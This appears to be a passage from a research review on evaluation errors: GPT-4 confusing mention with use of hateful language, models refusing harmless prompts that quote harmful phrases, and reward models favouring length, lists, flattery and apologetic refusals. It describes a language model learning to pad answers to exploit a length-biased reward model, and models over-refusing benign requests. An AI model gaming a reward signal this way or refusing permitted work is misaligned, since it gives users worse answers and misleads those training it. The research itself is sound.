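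Gligorić and colleagues also asked GPT-4 directly whether each text used or mentioned the harmful language. It mistook mention for use in 20% of the replies to hate and 23% of the replies to misinformation. Across both tasks, it wrongly flagged 15.8% of the replies it had misread and 4.5% of the rest. The researchers conclude that the first error leads to the second, which is plausible, but a confusing reply could cause both errors independently.

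Their experiment with prompts is better evidence, because it changed the prompt and kept the texts the same. The new prompt explained the distinction, stated that mentioning hateful language doesn't make a text hateful, gave examples and asked GPT-4 to reason step by step. The share of replies to hate that GPT-4 wrongly flagged fell from 8.9% to 1.6%, while the share of real hate it caught fell only from 80% to 78%. For misinformation, the share of wrongly flagged replies fell from 10.2% to 4.2%. Either the instruction or the examples alone produced roughly half of the improvement for hate. GPT-4 could evidently use the context in most of these cases, but did not do so reliably with the original prompt.

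MiniMax had a 16% error rate on quoted hate in 2026, so a newer model doesn't always do better by default. Models have less trouble with requests that mention a harmful phrase without using it. Yuan and colleagues tested 35 prompts such as "Translate the sentence 'How to make a bomb' into Spanish". DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.3 each fully or partly refused one, and the other two models each refused two.

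### Long answers and tidy lists

A reward model takes a question and an answer and returns a score for the answer's quality. Developers usually train it on pairs of answers in which people have chosen the better one. They then use its scores to train a language model, which learns to write answers that score well. If the reward model gives answers higher scores just for being longer, the language model learns to pad its answers.

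In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) varied one feature of an answer at a time: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. A language model rewrote each answer to add the feature, then rewrote it again to remove the feature. Reber and colleagues introduced this double rewriting to cancel unrequested changes. Three people compared the two versions. The researchers did this for 100 questions per feature and tested four reward models and three general language models acting as judges.

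The reward models preferred the longer version 60.1% of the time and the version with a list 89.5% of the time. People usually preferred the list too, and the models disagreed with the human majority on only about 13% of those pairs. They disagreed on more than half of the pairs for jargon and for vagueness. The strength of a model's preference therefore doesn't show whether the preference is false.

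The flattery results show why reward models and people have to be compared pair by pair. The models chose flattering answers about as often as people did, but disagreed with them on 40.6% of the pairs. If people and models each chose the flattering answer half the time, independently of each other, they would disagree on 50%. Like the imaginary "lottery" classifier, the reward models matched the overall rate but got many individual cases wrong.

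Bharadwaj and colleagues' preference rate is related to PS, since it measures what happens when someone adds the feature. But it compares two versions of the same answer, so even a tiny increase in score counts as a preference. Like the TCAV score, it records the direction of an effect but not its size, so it can't show whether a feature such as length is enough to make a bad answer score higher than a good one.

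Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested whether the length of a correct answer affects how often reward models score it above an incorrect one. For each of a set of school maths problems, a language model wrote a correct answer, averaging 171 words, and an incorrect one, averaging 184. It also expanded the correct answer to an average of 477 words without changing the solution. A reward model that scores only correctness should score the correct answer above the incorrect one equally often at either length.

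All five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested failed this test. The oldest, based on a model called DeBERTa, did no better than chance when the answers were similar in length. It chose the correct answer much more often when that answer was long, so its choices must have depended mostly on length. An ordinary accuracy test would have counted those choices as successes. Several newer models had the opposite fault and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. Fein and colleagues attribute this to training data that developers had selected in order to remove the preference for long answers.

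The experiment did not compare a long incorrect answer with a short correct one, which would have shown directly how often length outweighs correctness. It did compare a short incorrect answer with a long correct one, so the evidence against the newer models is clearer. That comparison still measures how often brevity outweighs correctness only in this kind of problem, and an essay or a medical question may need a longer answer. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) points out that penalising all long answers can remove useful content.

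Bharadwaj and colleagues ran into the same difficulty when they tried to correct their reward models by training them further on pairs in which the rejected answer had the unwanted feature. The models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length. For lists it rose from 12.6% to 17.3%, because the original models already gave lists about as much weight as people did.

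### Patterns in the answers people prefer

The data used to train or test a reward model can contain such correlations whether or not any model uses them. In the training data behind Bharadwaj and colleagues' reward models, people chose the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when only one of the two had one. Ravuru and Srivastava applied the first two stages of UNMASK, which find patterns and check them statistically, to RewardBench2, a collection of preferred and rejected answers for testing reward models. These are some of the patterns they found:

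| Subset | Pattern | Goes with | Odds ratio | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | A request for personal information, met with a refusal phrase | Preferred | 161 | 1.00 |
| Safety | Apologetic words | Preferred | 25.5 | 0.89 |
| Maths | "Let me help you solve this step by step" | Preferred | 22.7 | 0.86 |
| Focus | More than 300 words | Rejected | 6.4 | 0.82 |
| Factuality | Section headings | Preferred | 2.8 | 0.47 |

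Precision here measures how sufficient the pattern is for the label. The first pattern had a precision of 1.00, so it was sufficient for "preferred" in the sample, or very nearly so. (With no exceptions, the odds ratio would be infinite, so either the precision is rounded or the calculation includes a small correction.) Section headings made an answer more likely to be preferred, but their precision was only 0.47.

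These results describe only the data, because Ravuru and Srivastava tested no reward model, although they write that the results recover "known reward-model biases". The strongest correlation is also not clearly misleading. Refusing to give out someone's personal information is often the right answer, and a good reward model should then score the refusal higher. It would be a fault if the model also scored an apology above a helpful answer to a harmless request. Testing for that would take pairs of answers to questions like those in XSTest.

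In the Focus subset, answers of more than 300 words were mostly rejected, so a reward model with the usual bias towards length would lose points there. A model that penalised length, as several of Fein and colleagues' newer models did on maths problems, could gain points without judging the content any better.
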